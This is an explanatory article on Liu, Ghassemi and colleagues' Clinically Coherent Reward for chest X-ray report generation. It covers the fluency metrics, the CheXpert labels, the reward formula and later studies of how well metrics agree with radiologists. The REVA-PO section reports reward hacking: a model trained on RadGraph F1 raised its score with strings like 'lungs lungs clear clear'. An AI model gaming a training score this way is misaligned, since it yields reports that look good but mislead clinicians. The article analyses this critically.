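# Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues on clinically accurate chest X-ray report generation

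## The task, the papers and the scores in use

Chest X-ray report generation is the task of using software to turn a chest X-ray into the written report that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. It grew out of image captioning, in which software writes a sentence describing a photograph. Researchers also adopted captioning's scores, which count how many words and phrases the software's text shares with text that a person wrote for the same image. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* that this gets the priorities backwards, since a report has to state the right findings before it matters how well it reads. They trained a system with the Clinically Coherent Reward, which it earns for agreeing with the radiologist about the findings. The paper's last author is Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning for health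 care.

### What a radiologist writes

A report typically has sections for the patient's history, the reason for the examination, the findings and the impression. The findings section describes what the radiologist sees in the image. The impression is a short summary of the diagnosis that also draws on the history and earlier X-rays. Liu and colleagues generate only the findings section because it is the part most directly tied to the image.

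In the example they print, the radiologist rules out consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus instead of air), effusion (fluid around the lungs) and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), calls the outline of the heart normal, and notes that earlier congestion of the lung's blood vessels has cleared. Most of these statements are negative. Other statements in such reports are positive, such as "moderate cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), and many are uncertain. For example, a radiologist may write that a shadow "could be due to atelectasis" (a partial collapse of the lung) but that infection "cannot be excluded".

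Much of a chest X-ray report is template text, since radiologists tend to start from stock sentences and adjust them for the patient. In *Hybrid Retrieval-Generation Reinforced Agent for Medical Image Report Generation*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2018) found some version of "the lungs are clear" in 23.6% of the training reports from a public Indiana collection, and some version of "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" in 18.4%.

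Radiology reports contain many negative sentences partly because most patients do not have most diseases. Radiologists also need to say when the problem that worried whoever ordered the X-ray is absent. They rule out some findings far more often than others, as shown by the label counts for a Boston hospital in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). Radiologists there ruled out pneumothorax in 42,335 reports and reported it in 9,317. They reported atelectasis in 45,088 and ruled it out in only 937, presumably because few doctors order an X-ray to exclude it.

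Doctors act both on the sentences that depart from the template and on the word "no" in those that follow it. If a report omits a pneumothorax, the patient may go untreated, and if it wrongly includes one, a healthy person may undergo unnecessary procedures. A false finding can also change the whole diagnosis. Zewe, in *Study shows vision-language models can’t handle queries with negation words*, gives the example of a patient with tissue swelling. If the patient also has an enlarged heart, the cause is very likely cardiac, but without one there are several possible causes. Which error is worse depends on the setting. Liu and colleagues point out that in screening the priority is to miss nothing, while in intensive care, where doctors order an X-ray on strong suspicion, they need to be able to trust a positive finding.

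Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) note in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* that emergency physicians and intensive-care doctors often interpret a chest X-ray before any radiologist does. Liu and colleagues foresaw that generated reports could go straight to these doctors or to radiologists as drafts. In a later study of 23,960 radiographs, covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), AI-written first drafts saved a mean of 29.4 seconds of documentation time, though radiologists still have to find and correct any errors in the drafts.

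### The two papers

Guanxiong Liu and colleagues presented their work at the Machine Learning for Healthcare Conference on 9–10 August 2019. Liu and Tzu-Ming Harry Hsu contributed equally, and their co-authors were Matthew McDermott, Willie Boag, Wei-Hung Weng, Peter Szolovits and Ghassemi. Liu and Ghassemi were then at the University of Toronto, and Ghassemi was also at the Vector Institute in the same city. The other five were at MIT.

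A companion paper, *Baselines for Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, followed in December 2019 at the Machine Learning for Health workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in proceedings dated 2020. Boag, Hsu and colleagues (2020) tested very simple methods, down to picking an existing report at random, to find out what the usual scores mean, and found reason to doubt those scores. Boag, Hsu, McDermott and Szolovits worked on both papers. Gabriela Berner and Emily Alsentzer joined them for this one, and Ghassemi is not an author.

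Ghassemi now leads the Healthy ML group at MIT, which studies how to make medical models robust and fair. According to MIT News' *Improving health, one machine learning system at a time*, the group showed that models can recognize a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do, and that models tuned for good average performance do worse for women and minorities. Ghassemi was also last author of *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025), which returned to the problem of negation and found that models that link images to text handle words like "no" badly.

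### The data

Liu and colleagues used two collections of X-rays with reports. One of them, MIMIC-CXR, comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They started with an alpha version of 473,057 images and 206,563 reports, and removed duplicates (copies of the same X-ray with the brightness or contrast changed), which left 327,281 images and 141,783 reports. The hospital's team released the public version in December 2019, with 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations and an official division into training and test data. Scores from later papers are therefore not strictly comparable with the 2019 ones.

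Open-I, from Indiana University, is far smaller. After dropping entries without a findings section, Liu and colleagues had 6,471 images and 3,336 reports. The reports also use a narrower vocabulary, with 948 words left after removing those that occur fewer than three times, compared with 5,571 for MIMIC-CXR with a cutoff of five.

Ghassemi and colleagues split each dataset by patient, using 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. No patient appears in more than one part, so a model can't score well by memorizing a test patient's earlier reports.

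MIMIC-CXR also contains more disease than Open-I. Positive labels make up 16.7% of its disease labels, compared with 5.4% in Open-I. With 14 categories per report, that averages roughly two positive findings per report in MIMIC-CXR and fewer than one in Open-I. MIMIC-CXR also has about 50 times as many images, and the authors calculate that it has 156 times as many images from diseased patients. A system trained on Open-I therefore has very few examples of disease, which is what it most needs to learn.

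### Scoring the words

BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr are the usual fluency metrics. Each compares a generated report with the reference report, which the radiologist wrote for the same image, by matching words or n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words). For example, the generated sentence "heart size is within normal limits" shares the run "heart size is" and the word "normal" with the reference sentence "the heart size is normal".

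BLEU measures what share of the generated n-grams also occur in the reference. Four of the six generated words do (heart, size, is, normal), so p₁ = 4/6. Of the five generated pairs of neighboring words, "heart size" and "size is" occur in the reference, so p₂ = 2/5. BLEU-2 combines the two:

BLEU-2 = B × √(p₁ × p₂) = 1 × √(0.667 × 0.4) ≈ 0.52

B is a brevity penalty, which equals 1 unless the generated text is shorter than the reference. BLEU-4 extends the same idea to runs of up to four words and takes the fourth root of the product. The two example sentences mean the same thing, but their score is only about half the maximum.

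ROUGE is a family of scores, and the variant in use here, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the example that is "heart size is normal", four words long. In its simplest form:

ROUGE-L = length of the longest shared sequence ÷ number of words in the reference = 4/5 = 0.8

Implementations usually blend this with the same count divided by the length of the generated text.

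CIDEr gives rare phrases more weight than common ones. The weight of an n-gram is its frequency in the report multiplied by the logarithm of (all reports ÷ reports containing it). With natural logarithms, a phrase as widespread as the "lungs are clear" family, in 23.6% of reports, has a rarity factor of about 1.4, and a phrase in 1% of reports has one of about 4.6. Each report becomes a list of weighted n-grams, and the score is the average similarity of the two lists for runs of one to four words:

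CIDEr = (cos₁ + cos₂ + cos₃ + cos₄) ÷ 4

Here cosₙ is the cosine similarity of the two lists for runs of length *n*. It is 1 if they contain the same n-grams in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Liu and colleagues use a variant, CIDEr-D, that discourages repetition and mismatched length and multiplies the result by ten, so scores above 1 are normal. Following earlier work on captioning, they regard CIDEr as the best of the three.

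All three remain in use. *Automated Radiology Report Generation Based on Topic-Keyword Semantic Guidance* (2025), for instance, still reports BLEU and ROUGE results on these two collections, though now alongside scores for the findings.

### Scoring the findings

To score findings automatically, a researcher first has to turn prose into labels. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, built a rule-based program for this at Stanford. It covers 14 categories: 12 kinds of abnormality, support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding". The program searches a report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, applies rules about the surrounding grammar to each match, and then combines the matches into one of four outcomes per category:

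- Positive, if at least one mention asserts the finding ("moderate bilateral effusions").
- Uncertain, if no mention asserts it and at least one hedges ("may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema").
- Negative, if the only mentions rule it out ("no evidence of pulmonary edema").
- Not mentioned, if the report contains no matching phrase.

"No Finding" works differently. It is positive when no abnormality comes out as positive or uncertain.

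With labels for both texts, the comparison is simple arithmetic. Suppose the reference report asserts four things: cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, atelectasis and a support device. The generated report asserts three: cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and pneumonia. Two findings match. Precision is the share of the generated report's findings that the reference also asserts, 2/3 or 0.67, and the invented pneumonia is what lowers it. Recall is the share of the reference's findings that the generated report also asserts, 2/4 or 0.50, because the atelectasis and the device are missing. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

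F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 0.57

Clinical accuracy, the main clinical figure in Liu and colleagues' results, tends to be higher because it counts agreement in every category, including those where neither report asserts anything. The same two reports disagree in three of the 14 categories, so their accuracy is 11/14, or 0.79.

The labeler's output is a fair guide to plain assertions and denials but a poor one to hedged statements. On 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labeled by hand, Irvin and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.95 for detecting mentions of findings, 0.90 for negation and 0.77 for uncertainty. The labeler did worse when Johnson and colleagues checked it against a radiologist's labels on 687 of the Boston reports. Its F1 was still 0.92 for negated pneumothorax, but it was 0.47 for uncertain pneumonia. Irvin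 and colleagues also designed the labeler for the impression section, whereas Liu and colleagues apply it to generated findings sections.

### Systems before 2019

Most early report generators were image-captioning models adapted to write longer text. In *Show and Tell*, a captioning system from 2015, one neural network condenses the image into a list of numbers, and another writes the caption word by word from those numbers and the words already written. Its successor, *Show, Attend and Tell*, added attention, which lets the network weight different regions of the image for each word. Developers trained such models to assign a high probability to each next word of the human-written text, with every word counting equally.

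TieNet, which Xiaosong Wang and colleagues published in 2018, adapted this design to chest X-rays and also predicts disease labels for the image. It is the strongest earlier system in Liu and colleagues' comparison, but they tested their own version of it. Wang's group had not released the code, so Liu and colleagues rebuilt TieNet from the published description and had to choose how heavily to weight the disease labels in training.

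Li and colleagues built a system that, for each sentence in a report, either retrieves a template from a bank of stock sentences or writes a new sentence. On Open-I, it retrieved a template 82% of the time. They tuned the system with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces whole outputs, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to favor outputs like those that scored well. The reward for each sentence was the amount it added to the report's CIDEr score. On a larger collection of Chinese-language reports, this tuning raised CIDEr from 2.800 to 2.895.

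They checked the medical content afterwards by looking for ten common terms for abnormalities. On Open-I, their system's average precision for those terms was 12.1%, against 5.0% for the better of the two earlier systems they tested this way. Most of the abnormalities the system named were still wrong, and the reward, which was CIDEr alone, did nothing to discourage such errors.

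## Why a fluent report can score well and be wrong

A radiology report must first state the right findings, but fluency metrics measure only its wording. One word, such as "no", can determine whether the report says a patient has a disease. Much of the text is also stock sentences about normal chests, so software can match much of a reference report without recognizing anything in the image. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee correct findings. Liu and colleagues complain that captioning methods applied to radiology only optimize reports "to look real rather than to predict right".

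### What one word does to the scores

In their example, the reference report reads "no pleural effusion" and the software writes "mild pleural effusion". Two of its three words occur in the reference, and so does one of its two pairs of neighboring words:

BLEU-2 = √(2/3 × 1/2) ≈ 0.58

The ROUGE-L score is 2/3, even though the software reported fluid that the radiologist ruled out. Unrelated text or an empty report would have scored zero. A system that learns to raise its score therefore scores higher by getting the disease wrong than by leaving it out. Some correct sentences score lower than the false one. "The pleural spaces are clear" shares only the word "pleural" with the reference, and its BLEU-2 is 0 because the two share no pair of consecutive words.

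Longer n-grams help less than one might expect, because the negating word is often far from the disease. The radiologist's report that Liu and colleagues print contains the sentence "There is no focal consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax". "No" is the third word and "pneumothorax" the eighth, so no run of four words contains both. Suppose the software writes the same sentence without "no", and so reverses the radiologist's statement about three conditions. All seven of its words match, along with five of six pairs, three of five runs of three and two of four runs of four. The brevity penalty for the missing word is 0.87:

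BLEU-4 = 0.87 × (1 × 5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.61

For comparison, no system that Liu and colleagues tested got above 0.115 on BLEU-4 for whole reports.

CIDEr's preference for rare phrases can make matters worse, since "no" is one of the commonest words in radiology. Suppose that "no" occurs in 90% of reports and that "pleural" and "effusion" each occur in 60%. Their rarity factors are then about 0.11, 0.51 and 0.51. If the software shortens "no pleural effusion" to "pleural effusion", the similarity for single words is still

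cos₁ = √(0.51² + 0.51²) ÷ √(0.11² + 0.51² + 0.51²) ≈ 0.99

The missing pair "no pleural" does lower the score for two-word runs, to about 0.71 if both pairs in the reference are equally rare.

### Scoring well without finding disease

A simple way to test a metric is to score reports that can be right only by luck. In *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020) wrote one report from common sentences that describe no abnormality and used it for every patient in the Indiana collection, where about 76% of sentences are of that kind. The report scored 0.165 on BLEU-4 and 0.357 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.115 and 0.359 in the best published results for Liu and colleagues' system on that collection.

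The constant report can't tell a sick patient from a healthy one. Pino and colleagues confirmed this with the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it. The constant report's AUC was 0.500, the same as guessing. In one of their examples, the radiologist describes an enlarged heart and overexpanded lungs, while the constant report describes a normal heart and clear lungs. Only its last sentence, which rules out pneumothorax and pleural effusion, is correct. The report still scores 0.56 on BLEU and 0.676 on ROUGE-L.

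The constant report did worse on CIDEr, as expected of a metric that gives stock phrases little weight. It scored 0.293, far below the 1.490 of Liu and colleagues' system. But Pino and colleagues copied the other systems' scores from the original papers, so differences in how each team prepared its data may explain part of the gap. Their results also show that clinical accuracy can be misleading. The constant report's accuracy was 0.915, almost identical to the 0.916 of Liu and colleagues' system, because a report that never mentions a disease is usually right.

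Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on the Boston data. They trained a network called Noise-RNN only on the text of reports, so it produced plausible radiology prose without using the X-ray. Its ROUGE score was 0.272, against 0.300 for Show and Tell, which does use the image. Noise-RNN also outscored a method that copies the report of the most similar X-ray in the training data, both on ROUGE (0.272 against 0.244) and on BLEU-4 (0.074 against 0.057), although the copying method had higher clinical accuracy (0.818 against 0.803). CIDEr and BLEU-1 correctly ranked the copying method higher.

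Boag and colleagues found a similar reversal in their companion paper. They compared random clinical sentences, which were grammatical but unrelated to the patient, with the output of n-gram language models, which build text from short word sequences common in real reports. The random sentences scored higher on BLEU and CIDEr, even though the n-gram text was more clinically accurate. The more sophisticated models scored higher on both fluency and clinical accuracy, so fluency metrics do reflect large differences in quality. They are least reliable for comparing weak systems, where a developer could mistake more fluent text for more accurate text.

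The metrics do not even measure fluency reliably. Liu and colleagues' system sometimes repeated a finding several times in a report. When they deleted the exact duplicates, the reports became more readable but the CIDEr score went down.

### Agreement with radiologists

These tests use deliberately bad reports, and a metric that fails on them might still be useful for ordinary ones. Yu, Endo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Progress in Automatic Chest X-Ray Radiology Report Generation*, compared metrics with radiologists' judgments. For each of 50 reports from the MIMIC-CXR test data, they found the report in the training data that scored highest on each of four metrics. Six radiologists then counted the errors each retrieved report would contain if it described the test patient.

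The four metrics were BLEU, BERTScore, a comparison of CheXbert disease labels, and RadGraph F1. BERTScore uses a language model to match words by meaning. CheXbert is a neural-network successor to the CheXpert labeler, and RadGraph F1 measures the overlap in clinical terms and the relations between them. Yu and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well each metric agreed with radiologists. Tau is 1 if the metric and the radiologists rank every pair of reports the same way and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. For clinically significant errors, tau was 0.496 for BERTScore, 0.459 for RadGraph F1, 0.445 for BLEU and 0.418 for the CheXbert labels.

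This complicates the argument against fluency metrics, since counting words did slightly better than comparing diseases. Unlike BERTScore and the CheXbert labels, BLEU also ranked all five report generators that Yu and colleagues tested above random retrieval. When they fitted a formula to predict the total number of errors from BLEU and RadGraph F1, the two metrics got nearly equal weight. The formula agreed with the radiologists better than any single metric, though they had fitted it to the same reports.

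Part of the explanation may be that every candidate was a real radiologist's report that already matched closely on one of the metrics. When reports are that similar, shared wording probably does tend to mean shared findings. But BLEU did worse on false findings, the same type of error as "mild pleural effusion". The reports it selected averaged 0.607 clinically significant false findings each, about twice the 0.300 in those selected by RadGraph F1.

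BLEU did worse in later studies. In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had radiologists mark the errors in three candidate reports for each of 208 examinations. Across the 624 candidates, BLEU, ROUGE and RadGraph F1 had no significant relationship with the number of clinically significant errors, and reports with higher CheXbert scores had slightly more of them. GREEN, which uses a language model to look for errors in the report, did best. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) reports results for another 100 pairs of reports using Spearman's correlation, which also compares rankings. The table shows the agreement with clinically significant errors in all three studies, with signs set so that a positive number means better-scoring reports had fewer errors.

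| Metric | Yu and colleagues (Kendall) | Xu and colleagues, all candidates (Kendall) | *RadOT-Eval* (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.445 | −0.034 | 0.096 (BLEU-4) |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.027 | 0.195 |
| CheXbert | 0.418 | −0.074 | 0.413 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.459 | 0.011 | 0.159 |
| GREEN | not tested | 0.183 | 0.433 |

The low figures in the middle column come partly from comparing reports about different patients, since complicated cases offer more opportunities for error than normal ones. When Xu and colleagues compared only candidates for the same examination, BLEU's agreement with the radiologists was 0.153, not far behind GREEN's 0.195. If there were no ties, 0.153 would mean ranking about 58% of pairs correctly. BLEU can therefore help somewhat in choosing between two reports on the same patient, but it gives little indication of whether either is safe to use.

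Newer metrics that use language models to compare reports finding by finding do much better. *RadMatch* (2026) reaches a Kendall's tau of 0.79 on the reports from Yu and colleagues' study, where agreement between experts is 0.81. On Xu and colleagues' reports it reaches 0.52, more than twice the best earlier result. But *ReEvalMed* (2025) cautions that a high correlation with radiologists' error counts is not enough to show that a metric is reliable in practice.

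A model could instead judge whether the text fits the image, without a reference report, but negation could be a problem there too. Alhamoud and colleagues tested two medical models that link images to text, using chest X-rays from Stanford. In a control task, the models chose between captions saying that the image showed lung opacity or atelectasis. In the negation task, they chose between "shows" and "does not show" lung opacity. Performance dropped by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and by 33.2% for CONCH, a model built for pathology rather than X-rays. The drop may not be entirely due to the word "not", because the two tasks also test different medical distinctions. *NAST* (2026) makes the related criticism that such benchmarks don't compare a negated description with an affirmative one that means the same, such as "no pneumonia" and "aerated lungs".

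### The case for training on BLEU

The best evidence for a fluency metric is a system that became more accurate when trained on one. In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes chest X-ray reports. The model writes four candidate reports for each X-ray, and training favors those that score above the group's average. They considered BLEU-4, RadGraph F1 and an F1 based on the CheXpert labels as the score.

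CheXpert F1 varied widely among candidate reports for the same X-ray, even though it seems like the natural reward. For example, if a patient has a single finding, a report that asserts only that finding scores 1, while an almost identical report that misses it scores 0. Guo and colleagues found that training with this reward consistently collapsed early.

RadGraph F1 was steadier but open to reward hacking, which means raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure. In one example, a string of medical words beginning "lungs lungs clear clear" gets a RadGraph F1 of 0.750, while a readable and correct report gets 0.500. BLEU scores the correct report higher, at 0.167 against 0.029. Liu and colleagues had warned that systems could game fluency metrics, and RadGraph F1, a clinical metric, has the same problem.

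BLEU-4 varied less than CheXpert F1, but the two metrics usually placed a candidate on the same side of its group's average. They did so 75.6% of the time before reinforcement learning and 80.5% afterwards. Training on BLEU-4 raised the model's CheXpert F1 from 0.474 to 0.506, with gains in both precision and recall, while training on RadGraph F1 raised it only to 0.480. This fits with Xu and colleagues' finding that BLEU is more informative when all the candidates describe the same X-ray. But it contrasts with Liu and colleagues' 2019 result, in which the version of their system trained on CIDEr alone was barely more accurate than calling every patient healthy.

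One likely reason for the difference is that Guo and colleagues gave their model a list of the diseases a separate classifier had detected in the X-ray. They included these lists in the prompts when training the model before reinforcement learning, and kept them there afterwards. The classifier-guided stage alone raised recall from 0.353 to 0.431. A model that already has a list of probable findings can improve its BLEU score by describing them more as a radiologist would, and it is much safer to use word overlap to teach a model phrasing than to teach it diagnosis.

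Guo and colleagues also used RadGraph F1 to choose which saved version of the model to continue from. This probably mattered less, because RadGraph F1 had only a tenth of the weight of each fluency metric. Their choice of training data may have helped too, because they left out reports shorter than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) as too simple to learn from. This probably removed many of the stock normal reports that make high overlap easy.

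The classifier doesn't account for the whole gain. When Guo and colleagues skipped the classifier-guided stage and went straight from basic training to reinforcement learning, the clinical scores still rose by an average of 8.8%, and recall went from 0.353 to 0.393. BLEU-4 can therefore be a useful training signal, at least for a modern model that chooses among several reports on the same image. But they needed the CheXpert and RadGraph scores to show that the reports had become more accurate, since better phrasing could also have raised the BLEU score.

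## How the Clinically Coherent Reward works

Liu and colleagues used the CheXpert labeler in training. Their system generates a report, the labeler extracts findings from that report and from the radiologist's, and the reward depends on how well the two sets of labels agree. Apart from this reward, the system is a fairly ordinary captioning network for its time.

### From image to text

Liu and colleagues used DenseNet-121, an existing image-recognition network, without its final layers to turn the X-ray into numbers. The network divides a 256-by-256-pixel X-ray into an 8-by-8 grid and produces 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 regions. Another layer reduces the 1,024 numbers for each region to 256. The system also receives the direction of the X-ray (front to back, back to front, or sideways).

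A sentence decoder then works through the report one sentence at a time, starting from the average of the 64 regions. For each sentence, it produces a topic vector, which is a list of numbers that represents what the sentence will be about, and a stop signal between 0 and 1. The report ends when the stop signal exceeds 0.5. The vectors acquire their meaning during training, since nobody gives the network a list of topics.

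A word decoder turns each topic vector into a sentence. At every step it combines the topic vector, the average of the image regions and the previous word, and assigns a probability to each word in the vocabulary. Its attention covers the 64 regions and a "visual sentinel", which stands for no region and is useful for words that depend more on grammar than on the image.

This division of labor suits reports that consist largely of template text. Similar topic vectors lead to similar stock sentences, but the word decoder can still produce an unusual sentence. Liu and colleagues also noticed that when a disease name followed a word like "no", the attention maps tended to highlight everywhere except where the disease would be. They suggest that the system may be covering the rest of the image before ruling the disease out, though the maps don't show why the attention falls there.

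### Why the labeler calls for reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues first trained the network on next-word prediction for 64 epochs (passes through the training data). In this kind of training, the network continues text that a person wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, so early mistakes can lead to more. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) call this weakness exposure bias in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. To reduce it, Liu and colleagues sometimes replaced the radiologist's previous word with one the network had generated, and did so more often as training went on. They then switched to reinforcement learning for another 64 epochs.

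Neural networks normally learn from a gradient, which shows how a slight change in each parameter affects the training score. The CheXpert labeler uses hand-written rules to output a category, so it has no useful gradient. A slight change in the network either leaves a label at "negative" or flips it to "positive". Choosing a word involves the same kind of jump, because a small shift in the probability of "no", from 0.51 to 0.49, can determine whether the word appears in the finished text.

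REINFORCE, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues used, avoids both problems by working with the average reward over all the reports the network might write:

average reward = Σ p(Z) × r(Z)

Here p(Z) is the probability that the network writes report Z, and r(Z) is the reward for it. The reward for a given text is a fixed number, so only p(Z) depends on the network's parameters:

gradient = Σ r(Z) × gradient of p(Z) = average of [r(Z) × gradient of log p(Z)]

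The labeler therefore only has to supply a score. The network writes a sample report, and training makes every word choice in it more likely if the reward is above a baseline *b* and less likely if it is below. Subtracting *b* doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities of all possible reports always add up to 1, so the extra term is *b* times the gradient of a constant, which is zero. But a good baseline makes the gradient estimates much less noisy, and Rennie and colleagues regard noise as the method's main limitation.

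### The formula

For each category, Liu and colleagues convert the labeler's output into a probability that the patient has the finding. A positive label counts as 1, a negative label or no mention as 0, and an uncertain label as 0.5. They justify the 0 by arguing that each disease is rare, and even rarer among patients whose reports don't assert it. For the 1, they assume that the labeler is very precise. They found the right value for uncertain labels hard to assess and made it adjustable.

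If *a* is the probability from the generated report and *b* the one from the reference report, the reward is

CCR = Σ [a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)]

with the sum running over the categories. The first product covers the case where the finding is present and the second the case where it is absent. The table works through four categories for an invented pair of reports.

| Category | Reference report | Generated report | Calculation | Reward |
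|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | "moderate cardiomegaly" | "moderate cardiomegaly" | 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 | 1 |
| Pleural effusion | "small left pleural effusion" | "no pleural effusion" | 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax | "no pneumothorax" | not mentioned | 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Atelectasis | "possible atelectasis" | "atelectasis" | 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agreement scores 1 and contradiction scores 0, and the generated report scores 2.5 out of 4. It gets full marks for pneumothorax without mentioning it, the same score it would get for correctly ruling it out. A doctor who ordered the X-ray because of a suspected pneumothorax would see a big difference between a report that rules it out and one that doesn't mention it.

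An uncertain label in either report earns 0.5 whatever the other report contains, so the reward gives no guidance about what to write when the radiologist hedges. Such hedging is common for pneumonia. Johnson and colleagues list 28,431 training images with an uncertain pneumonia label and 26,199 with a positive one, though most of those labels come from impression sections. Changing the 0.5 wouldn't teach the system to hedge. If uncertain labels counted as 0.7 and the reference hedged, an outright assertion would earn 0.7, while a matching hedge would earn only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

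### The baseline and the weight on CIDEr

As a baseline, Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the reward in each category:

new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × latest reward

Suppose the averages for the four categories in the example add up to 3.2. The generated report's reward is 0.7 below that sum, so training makes the whole report less likely, including the correct sentence about the heart. The method separates good sentences from bad ones only over many samples. Liu and colleagues present the separate averages as an alternative to a single average for the total reward, but the two are equivalent in their written loss because the separate averages add up to the average of the total.

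They combine this reward with CIDEr:

combined reward = CIDEr + 10 × CCR

The baseline for CIDEr comes from Rennie and colleagues' self-critical training. It is the CIDEr score of the report the network generates for the same X-ray when it always picks the most probable word. This baseline adjusts to how hard each X-ray is, while the running average for CCR is the same for every patient. Reports on complicated cases will therefore tend to score below the CCR baseline even when they are good for those cases, which adds noise. Rennie and colleagues warn that REINFORCE is typically unstable without a baseline that depends on the context.

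Liu and colleagues chose the weight of 10 to balance the scales of the two rewards. But under these formulas, turning one contradiction into an agreement adds 10 to the combined reward, while most systems in their tests had CIDEr scores of around 1, so the findings affect the reward far more than the wording does. CIDEr still matters because CCR does not reward readable prose, or writing "no pneumothorax" when leaving it out would score as well.

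### When it pays to assert a finding

The formula has a further consequence, which Liu and colleagues do not derive. Let *q* be the probability, given the X-ray, that the radiologist's report asserts a certain finding, and suppose that it otherwise denies the finding or leaves it out. The expected rewards are then:

- Assert the finding: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q
- Deny or omit it: q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q
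- Hedge: 0.5

Asserting the finding maximizes the expected reward only if *q* is above 0.5. If ten patients each have a 30% chance of a pneumothorax, leaving it out of all ten reports earns a total of 7 on average and misses about three cases, while asserting it in all ten earns 3. Many doctors would rather have seven false alarms than three missed pneumothoraces, but the reward scores the two errors equally. Since most findings are rare and often hard to see, *q* will often be below 0.5 even when there is good reason to suspect the finding. Liu and colleagues attribute their system's low recall to the reward, which they say optimizes accuracy.

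Changing the objective can lower the threshold. If agreement on a finding that is present counted four times as much, asserting the finding would earn a higher expected reward whenever 4q exceeded 1 − q, which happens above q = 0.2. Using F1 as the objective also lowers the threshold. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, with well-calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5. If the highest achievable F1 for pneumothorax were 0.4, the threshold would be 0.2, and all ten patients' reports would mention it.

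F1 can also encourage a model to report a finding too often. Lipton and colleagues showed that a classifier that can't tell patients apart maximizes its F1 by reporting the finding for everyone. Guo and colleagues had a separate problem when their training on CheXpert F1 collapsed. Even so, F1 on disease labels is still used as a reward. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) describes a system that uses a version with extra weight for rare findings, alongside three other rewards.

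### How far to trust the labels

CCR can be only as good as the labels it compares, and the labeler is less reliable on MIMIC-CXR reports than on the Stanford reports that Irvin and colleagues used to test it. The table gives the labeler's F1 scores on both, first as a plain average over the categories and then weighted by how common each category is. The MIMIC-CXR scores are based on 687 reports and come from an early version of Johnson and colleagues' paper.

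| Task | Stanford, plain average | MIMIC-CXR, plain average | Stanford, weighted | MIMIC-CXR, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting mentions | 0.948 | 0.874 | 0.969 | 0.930 |
| Negation | 0.899 | 0.565 | 0.952 | 0.846 |
| Uncertainty | 0.770 | 0.470 | 0.848 | 0.628 |

The plain average exaggerates the drop in the labeler's performance on negation for most reports, because it counts every category equally and the labeler scored 0 on two rare ones, negated fractures and negated support devices. Some negation errors also don't affect CCR, such as mistaking a denied finding for one that isn't mentioned.

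The reward changes when the labeler mistakes a denial for a positive finding. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, give the example "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", in which the labeler marks the fracture as positive. Suppose a radiologist wrote that sentence and the system writes "no fracture". If the labeler marks the system's sentence correctly, the two labels disagree and the system earns 0 for a true statement. If the system had copied the radiologist's sentence, both reports would have received the same wrong label and it would have earned 1. In such cases the reward depends on wording, which Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

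Smit and colleagues also compared the labeler with a radiologist on the 687 MIMIC-CXR reports. The labeler's F1 over positive, negative and uncertain labels was 0.743, while one radiologist scored 0.805 against another. Since the radiologists also disagreed, some of the labeler's apparent errors probably come from ambiguous reports. Smit and colleagues' own neural-network labeler, CheXbert, scored 0.798.

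An audit in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that label errors come more from the labeler than from the radiologists. Two experts checked the labels of 120 MIMIC-CXR images, and at least one of them disputed the label in 71 cases. In 61 of these, the original report supported the expert, so the error arose in converting the report into labels. The sample was small and deliberately balanced across categories, so it doesn't give an overall error rate.

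### A labeler with a gradient

Five members of the 2019 team, including Ghassemi, later built a replacement for the labeler. In *CheXpert++*, McDermott, Hsu and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to imitate the original labeler, using its output on 602,855 sentences from MIMIC-CXR reports as the correct answers. On sentences not used in training, CheXpert++ agreed with the original 99.81% of the time. Always guessing the most common label in each category would match it about 91% of the time.

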